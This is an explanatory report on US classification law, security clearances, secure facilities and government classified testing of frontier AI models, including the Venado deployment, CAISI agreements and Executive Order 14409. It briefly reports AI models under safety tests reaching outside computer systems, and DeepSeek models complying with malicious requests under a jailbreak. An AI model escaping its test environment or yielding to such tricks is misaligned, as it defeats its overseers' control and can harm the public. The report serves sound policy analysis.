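*Executive Order 13526*, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets out the American system for classifying most national security information. An authorised official chooses among three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. "Confidential" is for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials should leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies.

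To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance (a favourable decision on their eligibility), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the information for their work. Some information is also in a compartment, which only people on a particular list may read, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance can't read everything marked Top Secret. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and methods. Under Executive Order 13526, a few senior officials may also create a "special access program" if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules aren't enough.

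Most people who mark documents copy the markings from their sources or follow a classification guide, which lists the facts an agency has already decided to protect, rather than deciding for themselves what should be secret. A scientist who summarises a secret test of an AI model must therefore carry its marking into the summary. If only a small part of a report is classified, under the order the author must put that part in a separate annex where practicable, so that more people can read the rest.

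Officials set a date or event at which the secrecy will end, normally within 10 years and at most 25. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exceptions. A leak does not end the secrecy, so an official may be unable to discuss a document that is freely available online. Penalties under the order range from a reprimand to dismissal and the loss of a clearance. Criminal penalties come from other laws, chiefly the Espionage Act. Under that act, mishandling national defence information can bring up to 10 years in prison, and passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death.

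The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. People who hold classified information may challenge its status and appeal to an interagency panel. Critics have nevertheless long complained that officials classify too much.

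Britain has used three levels since 2014: Official, Secret and Top Secret. It dropped its own "Confidential" level that year. Official covers most government business, and more sensitive material within it is marked "Official-Sensitive". Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official or contractor who makes a damaging disclosure can go to prison for up to two years. The National Security Act 2023 allows a life sentence for passing protected information to a foreign power.

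### Which private information the government can classify

Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. If an AI company used its own money and staff to discover that its model could break into a certain kind of power station, officials couldn't classify the finding under the order, however dangerous it was. They could ask the company to withhold it, as Anthropic and OpenAI chose to do with the methods behind their cryptographic discoveries.

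If the company made the discovery under a government contract, an official can classify it because it was produced for the government. Contractors and grant holders who find something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The government can also classify its own tests of a private model. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) notes that the June order on classified cyber benchmarks creates no mandatory licensing. The benchmark questions and the government's record of the answers can be secret while the company keeps selling the model.

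The 2009 order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items, such as a set of test questions, if the items together reveal something that none reveals alone. The ownership rule still applies, so the order would not cover a set that a private team compiled without government involvement.

### Invention secrecy orders

Patent law lets the US government restrict some inventions it does not own. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. These orders can apply even to inventors who worked alone and without public money.

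An order lasts up to a year, but the office renews it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. Inventors can seek compensation for losses the order causes, but those who disclose the invention anyway can lose their claim to a patent and face up to two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a device for encrypting data. The government withdrew it within months, after his university and other academics protested.

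The Act covers only people who apply for a patent. A company that discovers a dangerous way to draw out a model's abilities can keep it as a trade secret or publish it, and in either case no patent examiner reviews it. Invention secrecy is therefore more likely to apply to new hardware or an encryption device than to the results of a safety test.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified. The definition does not mention who owns or produced the data.

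Nuclear weapons data are secret from the moment they exist, even if an undergraduate works them out alone. No official has to decide that a particular document is Restricted Data. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson contrast this with ordinary classified information, which is open until the government acts to make it secret. The encyclopedia article *Born secret* reports that scholars regard the doctrine as unique in American law because it can criminalise discussion of information that is already public.

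In 2001 the Energy Department used the Atomic Energy Act to classify parts of SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed with private money. Ordinary classification under an executive order would have required the government to own or control the information first.

Access to Restricted Data requires a clearance and a need to know, as with other classified information. A person who discloses it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, can receive up to 10 years in prison. If they intend that result, the maximum is life. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a planned disclosure. The secrecy has no expiry date and ends only when the government decides it can release the data without undue risk.

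### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known test of the law was *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read public sources for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which *The Progressive* planned to print. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to prevent publication.

The government's lawyers conceded that much of the material was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument is a legal version of the compilation problem. The magazine replied that a writer who had no clearance and had used no classified documents had a constitutional right to publish his own conclusions.

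American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction against Morland's article, with some apprehension. He thought the case was different because the article contained technical information about a weapon, while the Pentagon Papers were a history, and because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect Restricted Data. He also feared that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

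While the magazine was appealing the ruling, a researcher found a report containing important weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September 1979, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that described much of the same mechanism. The government then dropped the case before a final judgment, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

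The case shows that a judge may stop a private citizen from publishing a synthesis of public facts. It is weak authority for anything more, because the ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, and the case ended without a decision on appeal. During the injunction, which lasted about six months, the dispute drew other people to the question, which made the secret harder to keep.

### When a model writes a weapon design

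Suppose a company's model is helping a customer with an ordinary physics problem and, without being asked, produces an accurate design for part of a nuclear weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the text may be Restricted Data as soon as the model generates it, even though no one at the company has a clearance or has ever seen a classified document. Executive Order 13526, by contrast, doesn't apply, because the government does not own the text.

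Zhang and Henderson think a court might well agree. They see a high chance of liability even if the model had only combined public sources, since Morland had done the same. They are less certain about the weights. If a developer publishes the weights and anyone can retrieve the design from them, the weights, or the part that holds the information, might be born secret from the moment training put it there. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and a filter reliably blocks answers that reveal the design, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

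A crime also requires intent or "reason to believe" that the information will be used to harm the United States. A company taken by surprise would seem to have neither, but Zhang and Henderson warn against relying on this defence. Once the government had shown that the magazine's article could cause harm, Judge Warren appeared to assume that the magazine had reason to believe it would. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models could find the warning used against it. If courts allowed this, a company that tests for nuclear risks and reports them would face more legal risk than one that doesn't test.

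The Constitution might protect the company, though probably not its model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a language model to create, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. They think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. On that view, if a model produces a weapon design that no human requested, nobody has a strong free speech claim to it, at least until a person decides to pass it on. A journalist who published the transcript would have a better claim. To stop them, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

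Mark and Scher apply the same test to proposals, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, to classify AI research in general. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, which might survive only if a court were persuaded that misaligned AI poses a threat of that kind. That argument is easier to make about a working warhead design than about a training method that might lead to a dangerous system several years later.

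The company may not be able to get the design checked, either. Much of the official guidance on which nuclear facts are secret is classified, and an official who told the company that the model was right would be confirming a secret. The prudent course is to stop copies from spreading and contact the Energy Department. Large developers already have people to call, but Zhang and Henderson doubt that informal contacts will work for smaller ones. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises classification concerns and a clear procedure for handling them.

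Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether secrecy is still the right tool. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He hoped to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium because it couldn't count on people not knowing how to design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government may do better to concentrate on the steps between a design and a weapon.

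### The levels compared

The table gives US law. Prison terms are maximums for a single offence.

| Level | Who decides | Legal basis | Who may read | Cost of a breach | How the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Author | None needed | Anyone | None | Does not apply |
| Publication with parts removed | Author; state law limits large AI developers | Author's choice; California's SB 53 | Anyone, except for the missing parts | Usually only to reputation | Author releases the rest, or others work it out |
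| Sharing with vetted people | Author or a trusted body | Usage agreement | Approved applicants | Loss of access; a contract claim | Author or trusted body releases it |
| Company confidentiality | Company | Contract and trade-secret law | Staff and partners under agreement | Dismissal and damages; 10–15 years for theft | Company releases it, or it becomes generally known |
| Controlled unclassified information | Agency | 2010 executive order and underlying laws | People with a lawful government purpose | Discipline, loss of contract or penalties in the underlying law | Agency lifts the control |
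| Export-controlled technology | State or Commerce Department | Export-control statutes | Americans, and foreigners whom the rules or a licence allow | 20 years | Department removes the control; for most Commerce-controlled technology, publication |
| Invention secrecy order | Patent office, at an agency's request | Invention Secrecy Act | Inventor and people the order permits | Loss of patent; 2 years | Office cancels the order or does not renew it |
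| Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Authorised official | Executive Order 13526 | Cleared people with a need to know, and compartment access if required | Loss of job or clearance; 10 years, or life or death for espionage | Set date, normally within 25 years |
| Restricted Data | Congress, through the legal definition | Atomic Energy Act | Cleared people with a need to know | 10 years, or life if harm is intended | Government declassifies it; no time limit |

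## Security clearances and secure facilities

A researcher who wants to put classified questions to an AI model needs a clearance, a work-related reason to see the questions, an approved room to read them in and an approved computer to run the model on. Different officials grant each one, and the work can't start until the researcher has all four.

### How a researcher gets a clearance

People in the United States can't apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency or contractor with classified work has to sponsor them. If an agency wants a physicist at an AI company to help write classified test questions, the company first needs a facility clearance, unless it already does classified work. A facility clearance is a decision that the government can trust the organisation as a whole, and it also requires a sponsor. Officials then look at who owns and controls the company, and they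 clear its senior managers.

Foreign investors or partners can slow this stage down. The minutes of a federal advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026), record a complaint that companies take months to answer the ownership form's question about agreements with foreign persons. Contractors also objected that the government evaluates universities as if they were commercial companies.

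Once the employer has its clearance, it confirms that the physicist is a US citizen and submits Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

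An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 government-wide guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence and money troubles. An old problem that the applicant disclosed and has since dealt with may not matter much. If the government intends to refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, it must give written reasons, and the employee can contest them before an administrative judge. In March 2026 the director of the Pentagon office that handles these cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure covers only people who had a sponsor, so it is a poor guide to how many researchers could do classified work if they wanted to.

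After a favourable decision, the physicist attends a security briefing and signs a non-disclosure agreement. The holder of each document must still decide whether the physicist needs to know its contents, so the physicist may write test questions without seeing the intelligence reports that prompted them. Access to compartmented intelligence requires a further nomination and briefing. An Air Force trial cut the time this takes by 60–80%, recovering about $100 million a year in lost contractor work.

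The checks continue as long as the person holds the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but it now runs automated record checks that alert officials to events such as an arrest. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2026 that DCSA had enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees in these checks. An unresolved alert can block a move to another project, and employers complain that they have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

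### Secret, Top Secret, L and Q

Most agencies name clearances after the classification levels they cover, but the Energy Department uses L and Q. An L clearance requires the same investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q clearance requires the same one as a Top Secret clearance.

The two systems differ mainly in how they handle nuclear weapons information, or Restricted Data, which has its own Confidential, Secret and Top Secret grades. An L clearance covers ordinary classified information up to Secret, but Restricted Data only up to Confidential. A Q clearance covers all three grades, subject to need-to-know, so people who work on weapon design at the national laboratories need one. The Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) can give its own cleared staff access to Restricted Data without a Q, but it requires an extra briefing for the most important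 design information.

An AI evaluator with a Top Secret clearance from another agency still needs the Energy Department to grant its own access before they can enter a nuclear laboratory and read its test questions. The department can usually rely on the earlier investigation, which saves time.

### Waiting times

The government publishes two very different sets of clearance waiting times. The contractor figures that ClearanceJobs reported come from DCSA. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the government-wide figures and comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the system.

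| Average time in days | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases | 243 | 197 |
| – starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| – investigation | 97 | 59 |
| – decision | 126 | 117 |
| Whole government, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Government target | 75 | 40 |

The government-wide rows use two broader categories, "high risk", which includes Top Secret clearances, and "moderate risk", which includes Secret clearances. They also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For high-risk investigations alone, including that tenth raised the average from 67 to 82 days in the following quarter. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the government-wide and contractor figures to the large number of military recruits in the government-wide data. The contractor figures are the better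 guide for a researcher at an AI company, and they imply a wait of about eight months for Top Secret.

More than half of that wait comes after the investigators have finished. In March 2026 DCSA told NISPPAC that clearing its backlog of investigations had moved the queue to the adjudicators, who had about 12,000 cases waiting. Intelligence agencies quote 9 to 12 months for their whole process and warn that an existing clearance may not speed it up. These numbers all deserve some caution. GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations which found that several did not record their processing times accurately.

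About 80% of new staff can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had supplied data the previous quarter. Starting work doesn't necessarily give them access to classified information. An agency can grant an interim clearance for that, but an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data. The delays also affect agencies that AI testing depends on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, a member of the TRAINS taskforce, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

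About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, and 1.3 million of them held a Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) reported these figures, which were still the latest official count at the time. The 4.2 million includes people whose current jobs give them no access to classified information.

### Who is shut out or delayed

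Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. A non-citizen with a rare and urgently needed skill can sometimes receive a Limited Access Authorization, but it covers information only up to the Secret level and excludes Restricted Data. A permanent resident therefore cannot help with a classified nuclear evaluation, even if they have worked at an American AI company for ten years and know the model well.

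The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, traced the careers of people with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers at US institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough proxy for nationality, since many researchers have become citizens and some Americans study abroad. Even so, an agency that recruits only citizens probably has a much smaller pool to choose from than AI companies do.

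Citizens with close ties abroad can get a clearance, but they often wait longer. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. Adjudicators ask whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through a relative, a business or a property, and the answer depends heavily on the country. A naturalised American whose parents live in Beijing faces harder questions than one whose parents live in Ottawa.

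People without a sponsor can't begin the clearance process. This especially affects academics and independent evaluators, because a group that wants to check a government's tests usually isn't doing work the government has asked for. Other people decide not to try. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, though it doesn't estimate how many.

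Britain also requires a sponsor. Its Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. Britain puts more weight on residence than on citizenship. Applicants normally need about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although some posts are open only to British citizens. A foreign AI researcher who has settled in London can therefore seek clearance for some secret work that is closed to a foreign researcher settled in San Francisco.

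### Secrecy for life and review before publication

The non-disclosure agreement has no end date. A researcher who leaves classified work after a year must still protect the information 40 years later, unless the government has declassified it.

Many cleared people must also show their writing to the government before anyone else sees it. Former CIA employees and people who have had access to compartmented intelligence agree to this by contract, and the requirement covers books, articles and talks on related subjects. The reviewers look for classified information and do not judge whether the work is correct. Scientists at the national laboratories send even their unclassified papers through a release review.

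American courts have enforced these agreements strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his profits because he had broken his agreement. Five former officials later argued that the review system was so vague and slow that it violated the First Amendment. They lost on appeal in 2021.

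These duties put AI researchers at a professional disadvantage. Universities and companies hire largely on published work, and a researcher who spent three years on secret evaluations may be able to tell an employer little more than the general subject. If someone else publishes the same result, the researcher can't claim to have found it first. Review can also make a researcher miss a conference deadline, and results in this field can be out of date within months.

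A clearance also makes it harder to speak in public, because confirming or correcting a claim can reveal a secret. As a result, the people best able to judge what a chatbot says about nuclear weapons are often the least free to comment on it.

### Secure rooms

Employees can keep Secret papers in an approved safe in an ordinary office building. Compartmented intelligence must be kept in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with controlled entry, alarms and walls that keep conversations from being heard outside. People leave their phones and smartwatches outside. Some rooms also need shielding, because an eavesdropper can reconstruct data from the faint signals computers give off.

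Building a secure room can take longer than clearing the people who will use it. Contractors told NISPPAC that official approval of a facility takes 12 to 18 months. They also feared that a new government tool for assessing stray signals would rate every case "high risk" and force companies into expensive refits. Since January 2026, however, companies that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, where classified material can be kept outside a safe.

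### Isolated networks and classified clouds

Classified computers run on networks that the government keeps separate from the public internet. The best known are SIPRNet, for Secret information, and JWICS, for Top Secret intelligence. Contractors also run about 4,550 classified systems under DCSA's supervision, some of which are a single machine. DCSA takes an average of 64 days to authorise a system.

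Isolation slows routine AI work. A researcher can't download a software library or send a question to a model on a company's servers. Staff must check every file for malicious code before they bring it in, and for classified content before they let it out. If secret data end up on the wrong machine, the agency that owns the data decides whether technicians may clean the drive or must destroy it.

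Classified clouds remove some of the need to build secure facilities. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres for Secret and Top Secret work, separate from their commercial ones, and agencies can rent computing power there. In 2024 Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud. Congress has also created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. A university running classified evaluations could avoid much of the construction this way, but it would still need cleared staff and a sponsor.

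A test may need isolation even if nothing in it is classified. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that AI models undergoing safety tests in 2026 had reached outside computer systems. This is a reason to test capable models in isolated environments. A company can build such an environment in its own offices with staff who lack security clearances. A classified network is necessary only when the questions, the answers or the surrounding data are secret.

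### The Venado deployment

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model weights. OpenAI had to hand over a copy of the model because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet and so could not use it as a remote service.

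Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that it ran the model o3 on its Venado computer. Scientists at first used Venado for many kinds of research. By late August, the laboratory had moved it to a classified network, where staff at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could use o3 with nuclear weapons data. They typed questions at their desks, much as they would with the public version.

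Venado's move to a classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects that had been using it. This was a large part of the reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons and one for less sensitive science. Models on an isolated network also become outdated, because installing a newer one requires another secure delivery. OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public on 7 August 2025, three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado.

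OpenAI also gave up much of its usual oversight, because it can't remotely monitor for misuse or update safeguards on a machine with no outside connection. The company therefore relied on people, and its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* provides for a review of how the laboratories would use the model and for AI safety advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances.

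The use of o3 on Venado shows how to bring a frontier model into a classified setting, but its purpose was weapons science rather than testing the model's safety. NNSA (2025) listed planned uses that included studying ageing plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", so some of the work may have been relevant to safety. A classified safety test could deliver the model in a similar way and use the same machine. It would also need secret questions, experts to mark the answers, and a way to tell the company something useful about the results when most of its staff have no clearance.

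## How governments test AI models in classified settings

Two US agencies do most of the government's testing of frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI centre tests models under agreements with their developers, and the NSA is responsible for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Both kinds of testing are officially voluntary. Since 2024, the NSA's role has grown, and the public has learned less about the results.

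### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set up both unclassified and classified testing. The Commerce Department would arrange "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. According to Lawfare, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy.

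The institute also had to write testing guidance for developers. According to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, the guidance had to cover how to measure a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons or automated cyberattacks, and how to check that safeguards work.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way to run rapid classified tests. The Energy Department received a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks. This arrangement let companies deal with a civilian office for most purposes, while agencies that hold classified information ran the tests that required it.

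In June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting the newest models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It gives defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", and it includes plans for an AI test range and a classified annex. Congress has also asked for testing standards for public models that intelligence agencies run on classified systems, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a summary of part of the annual defence act. Most of this testing checks whether the systems the government uses are secure and reliable. A model could pass all these tests and still be dangerous to release, because it would work just as reliably for an attacker.

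### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute joined with the national laboratories in the TRAINS taskforce, which it chaired. The institute could get access to new models that year but had few weapons experts. The laboratories had that expertise, but there was no general arrangement for them to test companies' unreleased models. Members contribute staff and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects NIST lists include cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

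Not all the members are weapons specialists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a founding member, sent the head of its generative AI programme and an applied research psychologist, Jessica Baweja. In the laboratory's announcement (PNNL, 2024), Baweja said the work helps determine whether a model presents risks to the public before its developer deploys it.

The TRAINS taskforce also lets evaluators from other agencies take part in the Commerce Department's tests and send comments. NIST updated its announcement of the taskforce in May 2026 but gave no results.

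### What companies and the government exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 its successor, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directions. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements.

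Federal laboratories and companies usually work together under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The company may contribute money, staff, equipment and premises, and the laboratory may contribute any of these except money. The laboratory must protect the trade secrets the company shares, and it can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. NIST has used CRADAs for its wider consortium of companies and universities. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, which set out how the parties intend to work together and leave details for later.

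Under the 2024 agreements, the companies offered access to major new models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Access doesn't always require a copy of the weights. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that an agency could use a model through a service the company controls or run it inside a government system. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. If the test computers are cut off from the internet and no classified cloud already hosts the model, the developer has to deliver the weights, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

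In return, companies receive feedback they can use to improve their products. The government can't give classified details to staff without clearances, so it might tell a company that its model is good at a certain kind of attack without showing anyone the tasks. The company then has to work out for itself what to fix.

NIST's announcements don't specify what else either side may withhold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably also decline to submit a particular model.

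### What the public has seen

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. PYMNTS describes all the evaluations as pre-deployment tests, but NIST's wording could also cover tests after release.

The public has seen reports on only a few government tests of AI models. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. The challenges were already public, so other researchers could repeat that part of the work.

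CAISI's best-known later reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI didn't need a company's permission for either evaluation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Its testing agreements also give it access to American models that other researchers can't examine, but much less is public about what it found in them.

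### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The White House then drafted an order on testing such models. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that the NSA might handle the classified tests. One draft gave the government 90 days with a model. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

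The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The Commerce Department, which had led the testing until then, has only a consulting role.

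The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that gave excellent instructions for making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Tests for biological and nuclear risks therefore still depend on other arrangements, such as the CAISI agreements and the NNSA's work with Anthropic.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order's text puts the 30 days before the release to partners, whereas Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* puts them before publication, so the public may have to wait longer than the article suggests.

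The White House order requires government access to come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. Officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free not to share. The order has no procedure for challenging a decision.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that the order gives developers no veto over the NSA's decision. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates, and under the order the label creates no duty for the company. The label would matter much more if another rule, such as an export control, came to depend on it.

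The Congressional Research Service is concerned that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It is also concerned that federal systems holding sensitive details about the models could attract hackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the framework is unpublished but not classified, unlike the benchmark and threshold.

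On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to discuss the framework. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the White House confirmed that only companies at the meeting would get the details. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle some of those details, so the framework may not have been final.

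Accounts conflict over who had seen it beforehand. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites sources who said that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the meeting. Both could be true if the text had changed since the draft.

The government did disclose that open-weight models are exempt from the tests (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The NSA can download these models after release and test them without asking anyone. But if it finds a serious danger then, the developer can't recall the copies already downloaded, so testing before release would be most useful for these models.

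Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask what criteria it used to assess models. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, explains these groups' worry that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a small one must decide whether to volunteer for a review it knows little about. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

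It was also unclear whether anyone was using it. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order.

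Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supports the NSA's role in testing but argues that published findings help other researchers build better tests. He also notes that CAISI's DeepSeek reports warned American businesses about insecure Chinese software. The government seems to gain little by withholding such reports, since foreign researchers can download the same model and run their own tests.

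The pause appears to have continued after the stated reason for it no longer applied. The agencies finished the framework in August, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

By then the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to an October report by The Information, relayed by Reuters. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

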